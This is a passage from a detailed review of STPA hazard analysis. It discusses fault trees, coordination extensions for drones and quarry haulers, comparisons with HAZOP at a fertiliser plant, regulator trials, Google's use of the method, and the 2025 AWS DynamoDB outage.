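3. The following truck's communication system fails.
4. The following truck receives the speed command but does not carry it out.

All four branches describe something that did not work as it should. The heavier follower fits none of them well, because it receives the command and brakes as hard as it can. An analyst could put it in the fourth branch, but nothing in the tree would prompt them to look for it. The STPA table at least prompts the analyst to consider when the same command is safe for one truck and unsafe for another.

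The tree also covers only the collision. Engineers could draw another tree for the lost fuel saving, but they would have to compare the two to notice that a wider gap reduces both the risk of collision and the fuel saving. STPA puts both losses in the same tables, so the conflict is easier to see.

A fault tree has an advantage over a list of loss scenarios because its gates show an engineer how many safeguards remain after one has failed.

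The traditional approach covers more than this one tree shows. Other trees in the study include distracted drivers, poor training and a motorcyclist who cuts in. Polinori and colleagues also followed another industry standard in a separate analysis of hazards that come from the limits of the intended design or from foreseeable misuse. Together, these methods cover much of what STPA covers, though no single table connects their results.

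### What the method does not provide

STPA gives no probabilities, so the analysis would be the same whether the late radio message behind B-3 occurred once a week or once a century. Axelsson and Kobetski would like to add numbers but note that the researchers behind STAMP discourage it because accurate estimates are hard to get. The fault trees have no probabilities either, because manufacturers usually keep their failure rates private and the study examined generic designs with no real components to measure.

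STPA also cannot prove that an analysis is complete. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action, which form the headings of the table, "provably complete". This is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command that it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the analyst still has to think of every control action, context and scenario. The table for the platoon leaves out steering, joining, leaving and the effect of hills. Baumgart and Punnekkat note that the list of hazards may also grow as analysts learn more about the product.

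The method also lacks a detailed way to rank its results. Because every result leads back to a loss, Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the losses and giving each result the rank of its loss. That puts A-2 above A-1, since injury matters more than fuel, but it gives A-2 the same rank as B-1, B-2, B-3 and B-4. A full analysis can produce hundreds or thousands of unsafe control actions and scenarios, according to Berger, so designers may have long lists of results with the same rank.

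Berger describes an optional scoring system to deal with this. The analyst scores each unsafe control action from 1 to 5 on the severity of the harm, how little time there is to respond, and how little the analyst knows about it, then multiplies the three scores. With invented scores, late braking in an emergency (B-3) might get 5 × 5 × 2 = 50, and a missed chance to close the gap (A-1) might get 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. The analyst can drop the low-scoring actions and look for scenarios only for the rest. The analyst then gives each scenario two more scores, for its likelihood and for how little the analyst knows about it. If the late radio message gets 2 and 3, its total is 50 × 2 × 3 = 300, out of a possible 3,125.

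These totals look more exact than they are. A severity of 5 does not mean five times as much harm as a severity of 1, and the scoring reintroduces likelihood as a guess on a five-point scale. Berger found that scoring redistributed the work without reducing it, although the ranking helped when designers used the results. Dropping an unsafe control action early also means that nobody looks for the scenarios that could lead to it, so Berger wants system experts closely involved in deciding what to drop.

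## Analysing coordination between several controllers

The platoon tables cover one control action at a time, as standard STPA does, but two actions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose two pumps cool a chemical tank and either one is enough. An engineer can safely stop one pump while the other runs, but if a colleague stops the other pump at the same time, the tank overheats.

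An STPA analyst can include what another controller has done in the context of an unsafe control action, as in "the engineer stops the left pump when a colleague has stopped the right one". But the four steps do not involve going through such combinations one by one, so somebody has to think of them.

Analysts using standard STPA do find some hazards that arise from interactions between controllers. Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021) applied it to an operator who supervises several drones by approving or rejecting plans from an automated fleet controller, and found 130 loss scenarios (*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*). In one of them, the fleet controller revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing one version before the next arrives. Frequent revision and careful review are each reasonable, but together they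 cause the problem. Two members of that team later co-wrote *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023), which still concludes that STPA needs more guidance to cover such interactions systematically.

Checking every combination of control actions soon becomes impractical. Three controllers with four possible actions each have 12 actions between them. If an analyst considers each action separately, as either given or withheld, there are 24 cases. Considering all 12 together makes 2¹² = 4,096 cases, and a thirteenth action doubles that. Checking only pairs reduces the number to 264 (66 pairs with four cases each), but the analyst would then miss any hazard that takes three or more actions to produce.

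These figures leave out timing. Kopeikin and colleagues count 16 combinations for two controllers that can each give or withhold the same two actions. They add eight cases for order, such as one controller starting an action before the other has stopped a different one.

### The automated quarry

In *Defining a Method to Perform Effective Hazard Analysis for a Directed SoS*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat report this growth at the quarry mentioned earlier, which Volvo Construction Equipment was automating. An excavator loads rock into a crusher, which drops the crushed rock onto driverless haulers that carry it to a second crusher. The fleet control system needs the position of every machine, and a site operator monitors production.

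The team had trouble completing either FMEA or STPA because of the work involved. They began with the engineers' blueprints, and including every item made the control structure far too complicated. The blueprints also left out some important signals, such as a manager's wave of the hand. The number of possible states multiplied as more machines interacted, and a software update could change a machine's behaviour after the team had analysed it. Hazards caused by control signals changing at the same time were especially hard to find.

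The team then simplified the method in three ways:

- They drew each constituent system as a single box, with nothing inside it. A hauler's start-up or maintenance break still counts because it affects other machines, but the analyst ignores how the hauler carries it out.
- They wrote use cases, short descriptions of how people and machines use each system, and analysed only the signals that appear in them.
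- They added a check for signals that could cause a hazard by changing simultaneously.

The added check indicated possible problems where two actors tried to change the same machine's state at once. That is useful, but Baumgart and colleagues do not report how much time the simplifications saved or what they might have missed. The use cases are the most doubtful of the three. People usually write them about how they expect work to go, so they may omit a hazard that begins with someone pressing the wrong button.

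### Handing over a hauler

*A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, a follow-up by the same team, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, examines a case of this kind. The site has eight haulers, and a worker with a remote control can take over any one of them, for example to start it in the morning or remove it for repair. The worker requests the hauler through the fleet control server. If the server approves the request, it commands the hauler to follow the remote control. When the worker hands the hauler back, the server commands it to return to automatic mode.

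Standard STPA identified 15 unsafe control actions for this exchange in a first brainstorming session. In one, the server releases a hauler by mistake during normal work, which could leave the hauler moving without a controller.

The team then modelled the exchange as a Petri net, a diagram in which markers move between circles that stand for states. They drew separate nets for the hauler, the remote control and the server, joined them, and ran simulations with different delays. In one run the hauler had markers in both "automatic" and "remote", and the simulation got stuck. A real hauler cannot be in both modes, but the result led the team to a danger that could occur in practice. If a worker hands back the hauler by mistake and immediately asks for it again, the server sends a command to go remote just after sending one to go automatic. If messages are slow, the server's record of the hauler's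 mode no longer matches its actual mode, and the hauler may end up in the wrong one.

Baumgart and colleagues conclude that STPA does not identify such situations, though their own table weakens this conclusion. STPA involves checking for commands that come too early, too late or out of order, but for the worker's request the table covers only a late one, which is harmless. The simulation exposed the problem of a request that comes too early, before the hauler has finished switching. A more thorough STPA could have found this problem too, but with the simulation nobody had to think of the early request beforehand.

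The Petri net model covered one hauler with only two modes, and the net grows quickly with each machine added. The team also found it hard to show that a net correctly represents the machines.

### STPA-Coordination

Another approach is to ask what controllers need in order to work together, and then look for what is missing. Kip Johnson (2017) took this approach in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson. (Elias Johnson, who led the study of the drone operator, is a different researcher.) The thesis extends STPA and CAST into STPA-Coordination and CAST-Coordination.

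Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* that coordination is more than communication. Drivers who keep to the same side of the road coordinate without talking to each other. At Überlingen, the controller and the Tupolev's crew were in radio contact, but the controller's instruction was not coordinated with the command from TCAS.

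Johnson identifies nine elements of coordination and four kinds of flawed coordination, which an analyst uses to work out how coordination could lead to an unsafe control action. The elements include authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding. The Black Hawk shootdown had problems with all five:

| Element | Problem in the shootdown |
|---|---|
| Authority | Two members of the AWACS crew each thought the other was responsible for tracking helicopters inside the zone |
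| Communication | The helicopters' radios could not receive the fighters' calls |
| Feedback | The head of the task force did not learn that the AWACS crew had stopped handing helicopters over |
| Predictability | The helicopters usually stopped at Zakhu, but that day they went on |
| Common understanding | The lead pilot took "Tally two" as confirmation, but the wingman meant only that he could see two helicopters |

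Such a table is much easier to fill in after an accident than before one. Johnson tried the method both ways. He used STPA-Coordination to look ahead at how drones could join military and civil flight operations, and CAST-Coordination to look back at a 2003 friendly-fire accident with a Patriot missile in Iraq. He reports that both studies found hazards, causes or recommendations missing from the official analyses. The drone study is the better test because it did not start from a known accident, but in both cases Johnson was analysing with a method he had invented and could read the official results.

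#### Later uses with aircraft and drones

Pennington and colleagues applied STPA-Coordination to a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one. They put the analysis into SysML, a modelling language many engineers already use, so that a change in one part could be traced through the rest. The modelling took 54 hours. The same group's *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) covers teams of people and autonomous machines.

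Researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment used the method to study the training of drone operators. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) examines a five-day course for a system called Valkyrie. Trainees alternated between the roles of mission operator, who gives the drones tasks such as following a vehicle, and vehicle operator, who handles launch, landing and batteries. They managed a small swarm of up to three drones.

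The analysts followed the four steps of STPA, with a control structure that included the two operators, the drones, their software and the instructor. They looked for unsafe control actions under each of the nine elements and turned the resulting loss scenarios into constraints on design and training. They drew on voice recordings, system messages and observers' notes from the course, including two practice sessions in February 2024, one interrupted by strong gusts and the other completed under low cloud.

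Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message from the other operator was an order or a suggestion, especially just after changing roles, which delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" came so often with several drones in the air that trainees missed some or responded late. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when the radio link dropped or a battery ran low, but trainees were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise or whether it would continue its task. The proposed remedies include displaying who has command authority, showing each task's status, and practising more varied scenarios.

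Stensrud and colleagues state that the resulting constraints and training directly improved coordination, but they give no measurements from before and after, so this remains to be shown. They had already seen lost radio contact and drones that did not behave as their operators intended before they chose the method, so STPA-Coordination mainly organised known problems and linked them to remedies. The study does not show how many such problems the method would have predicted for a drone that had not yet flown.

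### STPA-Teaming

A list of elements helps an analyst explain poor coordination, but the analyst can still miss dangerous combinations. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) develops STPA-Teaming to search through the combinations.

The analyst begins by describing how the controllers relate to each other, using seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values |
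|---|---|
| Types of controller | People, machines, or both |
| Hierarchy | One supervises the other, they are peers, or a mixture |
| Intent | Cooperative, mixed motives, or adversarial |
| Connectivity | Global, local, or disconnected |
| Exchange of information | They send messages, watch each other, or can only predict each other |
| Roles | Fixed in advance, changing, or improvised |
| Origins | Designed together, or meeting for the first time in use |

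Kopeikin also describes nine collaborative dynamics, or ways controllers affect each other's work. Four concern how controllers work together, which they can do by coordinating as peers, helping close each other's control loops, keeping their process models in agreement, or sharing authority over one process. The other five concern change. One controller may transfer authority to another, the division of authority may shift, a subordinate may become a supervisor, controllers may join or leave, and connections may form or break.

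Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from published descriptions of aerospace systems. On average, systems not yet in service had more of these dynamics than systems already in service. They warn that the sample does not represent all systems, but the difference suggests that designers are planning more complicated teamwork than existing aircraft need.

#### Searching the combinations

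The next task is to find unsafe combinations of control actions. Kopeikin looks for four kinds of problems with authority. A gap occurs when no controller gives a necessary command, and an overlap occurs when several controllers give commands that interfere. A transfer of authority may also go wrong, as it could with the quarry's hauler. Finally, authority may be mismatched, for example when two controllers follow different rules about who decides.

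Kopeikin uses an algorithm based on abstraction to keep the number of cases manageable, and software does part of the work. As a simplified example, suppose the three controllers from the earlier arithmetic can all give the same four commands, so there are 4,096 combinations. The analyst could start by asking only whether any controller gives each command, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 cases.

Recording only whether a command is given is too coarse, because it treats one controller giving the command the same as all three giving it, which hides every overlap. If the analyst instead records whether none, one or more than one of the controllers gives each of the four commands, there are 3⁴ = 81 cases. Only the dangerous or doubtful ones need a closer look to see which controller does what. The drawback is that a case wrongly marked as safe isn't examined further. This can happen when it matters which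 controller gives the command, for instance because the others have poor sensors.

For each unsafe combination, the analyst looks for causes first inside the individual controllers, then in the collaborative dynamics, and then in the rest of the control loop. Kopeikin tried this on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis of any system will probably find something new. A stronger test would give two new teams the same system and the same number of hours, with one team using standard STPA and the other using STPA-Teaming.

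In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Brittany Bishop, also at MIT, applied the method to aircraft that communicate by laser. Bishop chose it because the aircraft must keep a clear line of sight and point precisely at each other while they move. Neither can maintain the link alone. The analysis produced scenarios in which the aircraft lose contact through poor coordination as well as broken components. The loss is a failed mission rather than an injury. The system was still an early concept, so designers could act on the results cheaply.

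### Two drones and one landing pad

An invented case shows how the two methods differ. Two delivery drones from different firms, A and B, arrive above a rooftop pad that holds one drone. Each broadcasts its height and battery charge, and the other receives them correctly. Firm A's drones are programmed to let the lower drone land first, while firm B's let the one with less charge land first. Each rule works well when all the drones belong to the same firm.

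There are two hazards. The drones may get too close to each other (H-1), or a drone may stay in the air until it has too little charge to reach a safe landing place (H-2).

An analyst using STPA-Coordination would go through the elements of coordination. On authority, the analyst would find that each firm has decided for itself which drone lands first. Communication looks fine, since every message arrives, but the firms lack a common understanding because they draw different conclusions from the same messages. The analyst would also ask what a message such as "pad clear" means. If firm A's drone sends it when its motors start, but firm B's software treats it as proof that the drone has gone, drone B may descend while drone A is climbing, and the two could collide.

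An analyst using STPA-Teaming would classify the drones as peers with mixed motives that firms designed separately. Both firms want to avoid a crash, but each wants its own parcel delivered first. The analyst would then list the combinations. For the command to descend, there are four:

| Drone A | Drone B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descends | Descends | Overlap: they may collide over the pad (H-1) |
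| Descends | Waits | Safe |
| Waits | Descends | Safe |
| Waits | Waits | Gap: if this continues, both run low on charge (H-2) |

Descending and waiting each appear in both safe and unsafe rows, so neither action is safe or unsafe by itself. The firms' rules can produce both unsafe rows. If drone A is lower and drone B has less charge, each drone has priority under its own rule, and both descend. If drone A is higher and has less charge, each drone must give way under its own rule, and both wait.

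An analyst using the coordination elements quickly finds the cause, which is that the firms have different rules. But an analyst thinking about collisions could stop there and never consider two drones waiting for each other. The table of combinations includes that case even if no one expects it. It doesn't explain why both drones would wait, so the analyst still has to look for a mismatch between their rules.

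The table also prompts the analyst to ask what happens when a third drone arrives, since changing membership is one of the nine dynamics. With three drones there are eight combinations of descending and waiting, and exactly one drone descends in only three of them. But the table covers only the actions listed in it. If the analyst does not know that firm B's drones can also lower a parcel on a cable while they hover, no row will show drone A flying into the cable.

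For this pad, it would be better to list the combinations first and then use the coordination elements to explain the unsafe ones. With a dozen drones and many more commands, even the shortened list might take too long, so starting with the elements would be more practical.

### Access to other firms' designs

Both methods need information about every controller. The analyst at the pad needed to know firm B's priority rule, what it meant by "pad clear" and its full list of commands. At the quarry, engineers shared their blueprints with the analysts. In Norway, the analysts worked for the institute that ran the drone programme. Rival delivery firms have less reason to share this information, and firm B's priority rule may be a commercial secret.

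STPA-Teaming allows for controllers that different firms designed separately and that interact only once in use. Putting the drones in that category lets the analyst anticipate that information will be missing, but doesn't provide it.

Firm A can reduce some of the risk by assuming the worst about drone B. It can forbid its drone to descend unless the pad and the air above it are clear, and require it to fly home while it still has enough charge. The first limit makes a collision during descent less likely, and the second prevents H-2 for firm A's drone. Neither protects a drone that is already on the pad from another one landing on top of it. If firm B is equally cautious, both drones may hover and then return home, which is safe but leaves their parcels undelivered.

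To do better, the firms have to share some information, though perhaps not much. The quarry team draws each system as one box, which suggests a limit on what they need to share. Each firm could disclose the signals its drone sends, what they mean, how the drone responds to signals from others, and what it can do near the pad, without showing its software. The other firm would then have to trust the description. Alternatively, the owner of the pad could set one landing order for everyone. Each firm would still have to show that its drone follows that order, but would no longer need to know its rival's rule.

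## How well STPA works: comparisons and criticisms

The evidence for STPA comes mainly from exercises in which people trained in the method examined a system that others had already analysed. John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, took part in the three exercises described most fully here, one at a fertiliser plant and two with nuclear and aviation regulators. Google has also published accounts of its own use of STPA. Leveson wrote in 2026 that researchers had made very few scientific comparisons between STPA and HAZOP, and that the published ones often compared expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners.

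### The fertiliser plant fire

In 2022, Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and Thomas presented the comparison that Leveson considers the most scientific so far. It concerns the carbon dioxide removal system of a real fertiliser plant, which people and automatic controllers ran together.

A HAZOP team analysed the system before the plant started up. Its facilitators had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, most of them about things like interlocks, alarms and procedures. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the team had not identified a requirement to close a valve supplying seal gas when the methanator (a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane) shut itself down.

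An STPA team then analysed the same system. Its members knew nothing about the fire. They could ask questions, but they received only design information from before the start-up. According to the study's abstract, the team anticipated both the causes of the fire and the repairs that the plant made afterwards. Both teams found ordinary physical problems such as a blocked valve, but Leveson reports that the HAZOP team did not adequately consider missing feedback, unsafe logic in the automation or conflicting commands, such as an automatic shutdown while a person is opening a valve.

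The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. If "time" means hours worked per member, the STPA team used less than a quarter of the labour, although its members knew the plant less well.

This is a good result for STPA, but the way the researchers chose the case favours it. Suppose HAZOP and STPA each catch 90 per cent of dangerous flaws, independently of each other. If researchers study only flaws that a HAZOP team missed, an STPA team will catch 90 per cent of them, even though the two methods are equally good. A fair comparison would also include accidents at plants that had used STPA. Together, the two methods would miss only 1 per cent of the flaws in this example, so the fire is better evidence for adding STPA to HAZOP than for replacing HAZOP with STPA.

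Leveson's account also doesn't list any problems that the HAZOP team found and the STPA team missed. Thomas co-developed STPA, so he had an interest in the outcome. A comparison at one plant is enough to show that a competent HAZOP can miss a serious flaw that STPA analysts can find, but not how often that happens.

### Trials with regulators

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes a trial of STPA by 59 staff members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They attended some of the six seminars and four workshops, as well as a forum on how STPA relates to probabilistic risk assessment. They learned the basic concepts and found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Experience with the older methods didn't stop them from learning STPA, and some of the best performers were specialists in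 probabilistic risk assessment.

The participants ranged from summer hires to people with more than 20 years of experience, and attended when their other work allowed. Those who missed a session were confused in the next one. The sessions gave participants a basic familiarity with STPA but were no substitute for the 80-hour training course. Staff concluded that STPA would be a suitable complement to existing reviews.

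The staff were more cautious in the part of the report they wrote themselves. They worried about an applicant who wants to use a safety system without diverse backups, which are built differently so that one design mistake can't disable them all. The applicant might argue that this is safe because an STPA has identified every significant hazard. The staff pointed out that an STPA's quality depends on the people who do it, and that the NRC had no criteria for judging their competence or their results. They wanted to try the method on a real project before they had to decide such a case.

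*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a similar project sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The participants were specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, NASA and ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. More than 80 per cent had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. They learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard process. The organisers then revealed what had gone wrong with those systems in use, and the participants compared these events with their own findings and with the original assessments.

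The participants found flaws in design, requirements and operations that independent teams had overlooked, and they recommended making STPA part of modern safety assessment, though the report isn't FAA policy. Most also believed that STPA would be more reliable than current practice at catching the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. This belief is much weaker evidence than the flaws they found, because the 737 MAX's problems were already well known in aviation.

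Both projects have the same selection problem as the fertiliser study, because participants examined systems in which the standard methods had already missed something. But they add evidence that people who didn't invent STPA can learn it and find real flaws with some help.

### STPA at Google

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), whose main example is a system that puts road closures on Google Maps. An outside supplier sends a series of snapshots, each listing all current closures. The software compares each snapshot with the previous one and sends Maps commands to add or delete closures to match the changes.

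Suppose 25th Street closes and appears in the second snapshot, but the command to add the closure never takes effect on the map. The third snapshot also lists 25th Street, so the software detects no change from the second and sends no new command. The street stays open on the map for as long as the closure lasts, and drivers may be sent towards it. Every component follows its design, but in the software's process model the map always matches the last snapshot, and the software gets no feedback to correct this.

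The engineers found the flaw in a design document and changed the design. They put the effort at 26 engineer-hours, compared with months of work if the flaw had been found later. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) states that STPA has prevented major incidents. Prevented incidents can't be observed, and the estimate of "months" comes from people who promote the method. Readers can still follow the reasoning about 25th Street and confirm that the flaw was real.

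Google also had an outage in 2021 of a kind that STPA is meant to prevent. Google's Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss described it in an article published by USENIX, a computing association. A program that reduces unused computing quotas received a wrong figure for how much a critical service was using. It calculated a much smaller quota, then waited several weeks to give people time to intervene. Nobody received a message about the pending cut, so it went ahead and caused a significant outage.

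Falzone and Treynor Sloss use the case to explain STPA, but they don't claim that an analysis had predicted it. They report that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios before they could cause outages. There was no second team using another method, so it isn't clear how many of these scenarios an ordinary design review would also have found.

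Few comparisons come from people with no stake in STPA. VTT, a Finnish research organisation, briefly compared it with fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP for nuclear control systems at the end of a review of the methods. Researchers are working on how to validate STPA. EuroSTAMP's *Book of abstracts and presentations* (2024) includes a talk on validating it when regulators must approve autonomous ships.

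### Cost and volume of results

The quarry team struggled to complete an STPA because of the work involved, and an analysis can produce thousands of results. Supporters reply that the effort is modest compared with that of repairs. Besides the 26 hours on road closures, they can point to *STPA for Program Management* (2025), which describes a Google programme for choosing training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, which came to roughly 50 hours of work between them. They called the result accurate but "not exhaustive".

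That qualification matters because an analyst can shorten any analysis by stopping early. The figures also leave out training, which Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, puts at about 40 hours, more than the engineers spent on the road closures. Leveson writes that comparisons in other industries found STPA cheaper than standard techniques, particularly once analysts had experience, but she accepts that its cost still needs to be compared with that of HAZOP.

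The problem of volume is partly one of ranking. As an alternative to the scoring system described earlier, Klein and colleagues chart each proposed repair by impact and effort. They call high-impact, low-effort repairs "quick wins" and low-impact, high-effort ones "thankless tasks". Ranking repairs rather than dangers suits a team that has to plan its next few months, but it could give a severe hazard low priority because the repair is difficult.

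Another approach, developed by Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo in a 2021 thesis that MIT summarises, uses a risk matrix that replaces likelihood with the effectiveness of the measures against each scenario. They tried it on a future rotary-wing aircraft. A danger that designers have removed ranks below one that depends on a pilot noticing a warning. This avoids made-up probabilities, but two equally well-controlled scenarios would get the same rank even if one came up every day and the other once in a decade.

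Ranking repairs is easier within one company, where the organisation that pays for a repair also benefits from it. In a line of vehicles with different owners, the owner who would pay for a repair and the owners who would benefit might rank it in opposite ways.

### No test of completeness

Klein and colleagues overstate what STPA produces when they describe its output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". Thomas argues that a complete set of unsafe control actions would fully define the limits of safe behaviour, but he labels his own chart of possible causes as not intended to be complete. An analyst also cannot tell whether the set of unsafe control actions is complete. The platoon's tables left out hills, for example, and an analyst could not have discovered this from the tables alone.

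The usual reply, which is true, is that no other method offers such a test either. The list of 436 actions at the fertiliser plant still missed the cause of a fire. The reply is a good one for someone choosing between methods, but it doesn't help the NRC staff, whose difficult case was an applicant relying on the claim that nothing was missing.

Analysts could at least estimate how many scenarios they have missed by using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams analyse the same system separately. One finds 40 scenarios and the other finds 30, 20 of which the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it has probably found about half of all scenarios, which suggests a total of about 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about 10 are still missing.

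The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find, and neither is likely. If both teams start from the same control structure, they will both miss anything involving a controller that isn't in it, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate would still be more informative than a claim that the analysis is comprehensive, and it would measure how much the results depend on who does the analysis.

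### Dependence on the analyst's diagram

Every later step of STPA depends on the control structure drawn in the second step. Google's engineers could easily have overlooked the missing feedback between the closure software and the map if they had drawn the two as one box. But they might never have finished if they had drawn every program separately.

In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus found that choosing the right level of detail was a major difficulty in a two-day workshop. Its seven participants modelled seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. A typical structure for a Google system now has 10 to 15 boxes. Google later taught all four steps in three days, with examples from its own software. But only about half of those who registered for the first workshop came, and most attendees didn't go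 on to analyse their own systems.

Defenders of STPA reply that training and an experienced facilitator deal with the problem. Thomas reports from the NRC trials that a small team with varied backgrounds "can achieve consistent results". That doesn't show that two teams working separately would draw the same structure or find the same hazards, which a regulator would want to know.

Engineers now also have a standard for what counts as a proper STPA. SAE, an engineering standards body, published J3307 in March 2025. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, used it to audit a government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without getting the results its sponsors expected. (This is William Young, who developed a version of STPA for security.) They scored 70 items from 0, for "not addressed", to 3, for "fully addressed":

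| Score | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The team was talented but had no formal STPA training, no experienced facilitator and no plan for reviewing the work. Thomas and Young concluded that the team had used STPA's vocabulary without carrying out most of its steps, so the method itself hadn't failed. They acknowledged that the standard didn't exist before March 2025, so part of the low score reflects rules the team couldn't have known.

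With 57 zeros, their diagnosis is convincing. But it is risky as a general defence, because supporters can credit STPA with every good result and blame the analysts for every bad one. Leveson's complaint about beginners in published comparisons can be used in the same way. An auditor could avoid this by scoring an analysis against J3307 before anyone knows whether it succeeded. If high-scoring analyses then missed as many accidents as low-scoring ones, the method would be at fault. The project also counts against STPA in one respect, because capable engineers spent years on it without noticing that they were applying STPA wrongly.

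### The dispute over probabilities

The NRC asks three questions about any risk: what can go wrong, what the consequences would be, and how likely it is. STPA addresses the first two but doesn't produce a numerical probability for the third. Critics object that without this probability, nobody can tell whether a plant is safe enough or which of two repairs should come first.

Leveson rejects the usual definition of risk, which combines the probability of failures with their severity. She defines it by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, partly because nobody has a failure rate for a requirement that designers forgot to write. The specialists in the FAA project similarly noted that a new technology has no operating history from which to estimate failure rates before it goes into service.

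Probabilities can still be useful once STPA has found a scenario. Suppose, with invented figures, that Google Maps receives 50,000 road closures a day and loses one command in 100,000. The flaw would then leave a closed road open on the map about once every two days. If it lost only one in 100 million, that would happen about once in five and a half years. At the design stage, when adding feedback costs little, engineers can repair the flaw without knowing the figure. They need it when the repair is expensive or when they must choose between repairs.

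The nuclear industry is trying to combine STPA with probabilistic risk assessment. NEI, its US trade association, has proposed using STPA with insights from such assessments to deal with design mistakes that could disable several digital safety systems at once. In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) studied the backup cooling system for the refuelling pool at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. STPA can supply scenarios that a fault tree would have left out, and analysts can add probabilities where they have data. But scenarios without data may drop out of the total, as though their probability were zero. Analysts who can't estimate the chance that an assumption is wrong should list the assumption beside the calculated figure.

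Leveson is right that a precise probability calculated from an incomplete list of dangers is misleading. That is a reason to find the dangers first, but good data on how often a message gets lost is still worth using.

### Systems with several owners

The fertiliser plant had one operator, Google's engineers were analysing Google's software, and the regulators' trials dealt mainly with equipment for a particular plant or aircraft. Some of these findings should also apply to networks. A controller that gets no feedback about the true state of what it controls is dangerous whoever owns it, and the reasoning about 25th Street would be the same if one firm ran the closure software and another ran the map.

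The low costs are much less likely to carry over. The STPA team at the fertiliser plant could ask about the design whenever it needed to, and Google's engineers could add the missing feedback themselves. If the map belonged to another firm, the engineers would have to persuade that firm to send the feedback.

Analysts have applied STPA to systems with many owners, as in the laboratory data study mentioned earlier. In another study, MIT researchers used it to examine medical tests that people take at home or at the bedside, and found that oversight was scattered or missing. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) covers air taxis, whose operation involves several stakeholders. These studies show that STPA can be used on such systems, but they don't compare it with another method on the same network. The claim that STPA finds more than other methods in systems with many owners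 therefore rests on results from single plants and products.

According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the specialists in the FAA project also pointed out that a company that discovers new hazards with a more powerful method has little reason to tell its regulator, because doing so could delay certification and bring more scrutiny. This problem could be worse in a network, where the company would have even less reason to tell a competitor whose drones use the same landing pad.

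## Recent failures of interacting automated infrastructure

Three large automated networks failed in 2025: an Amazon cloud service, a fleet of driverless taxis in San Francisco, and the power grid of Spain and Portugal. Their operators or official investigators later described the failures in detail. Amazon controlled nearly everything that went wrong in its service. The taxis had one owner but shared the city's streets with others, and many companies owned parts of the grid.

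### The Amazon cloud outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region, and disruption continued until the following afternoon. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

Programs find DynamoDB by name. DNS, the internet's address directory, converts that name into the numerical addresses of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that keep DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan for which ones to use. Three DNS Enactors put these plans into effect. They run independently in separate locations so that if one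 fails, the others can continue.

The outage began with two Enactors, called A and B here. The plan numbers are invented, but the steps follow AWS's account:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts applying it to one DynamoDB address after another.
2. A runs into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner keeps writing new plans, up to plan 130.
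3. Enactor B picks up plan 130 and quickly applies it to every address.
4. B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same moment, A reaches the main address for the region and replaces plan 130 with plan 100.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 100, which leaves the main address pointing to nothing.

The deletion also left the records inconsistent, and no Enactor could apply a newer plan. Engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the outage began.

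The system failed to enforce two safety constraints: an old plan must not replace a newer one, and nothing may delete a plan in use. Enactor A's process model was correct when A made its check but out of date by the time A acted. B's clean-up rule treated old plans as unused. A needed to check again just before writing, and B needed feedback about which plan each address was using.

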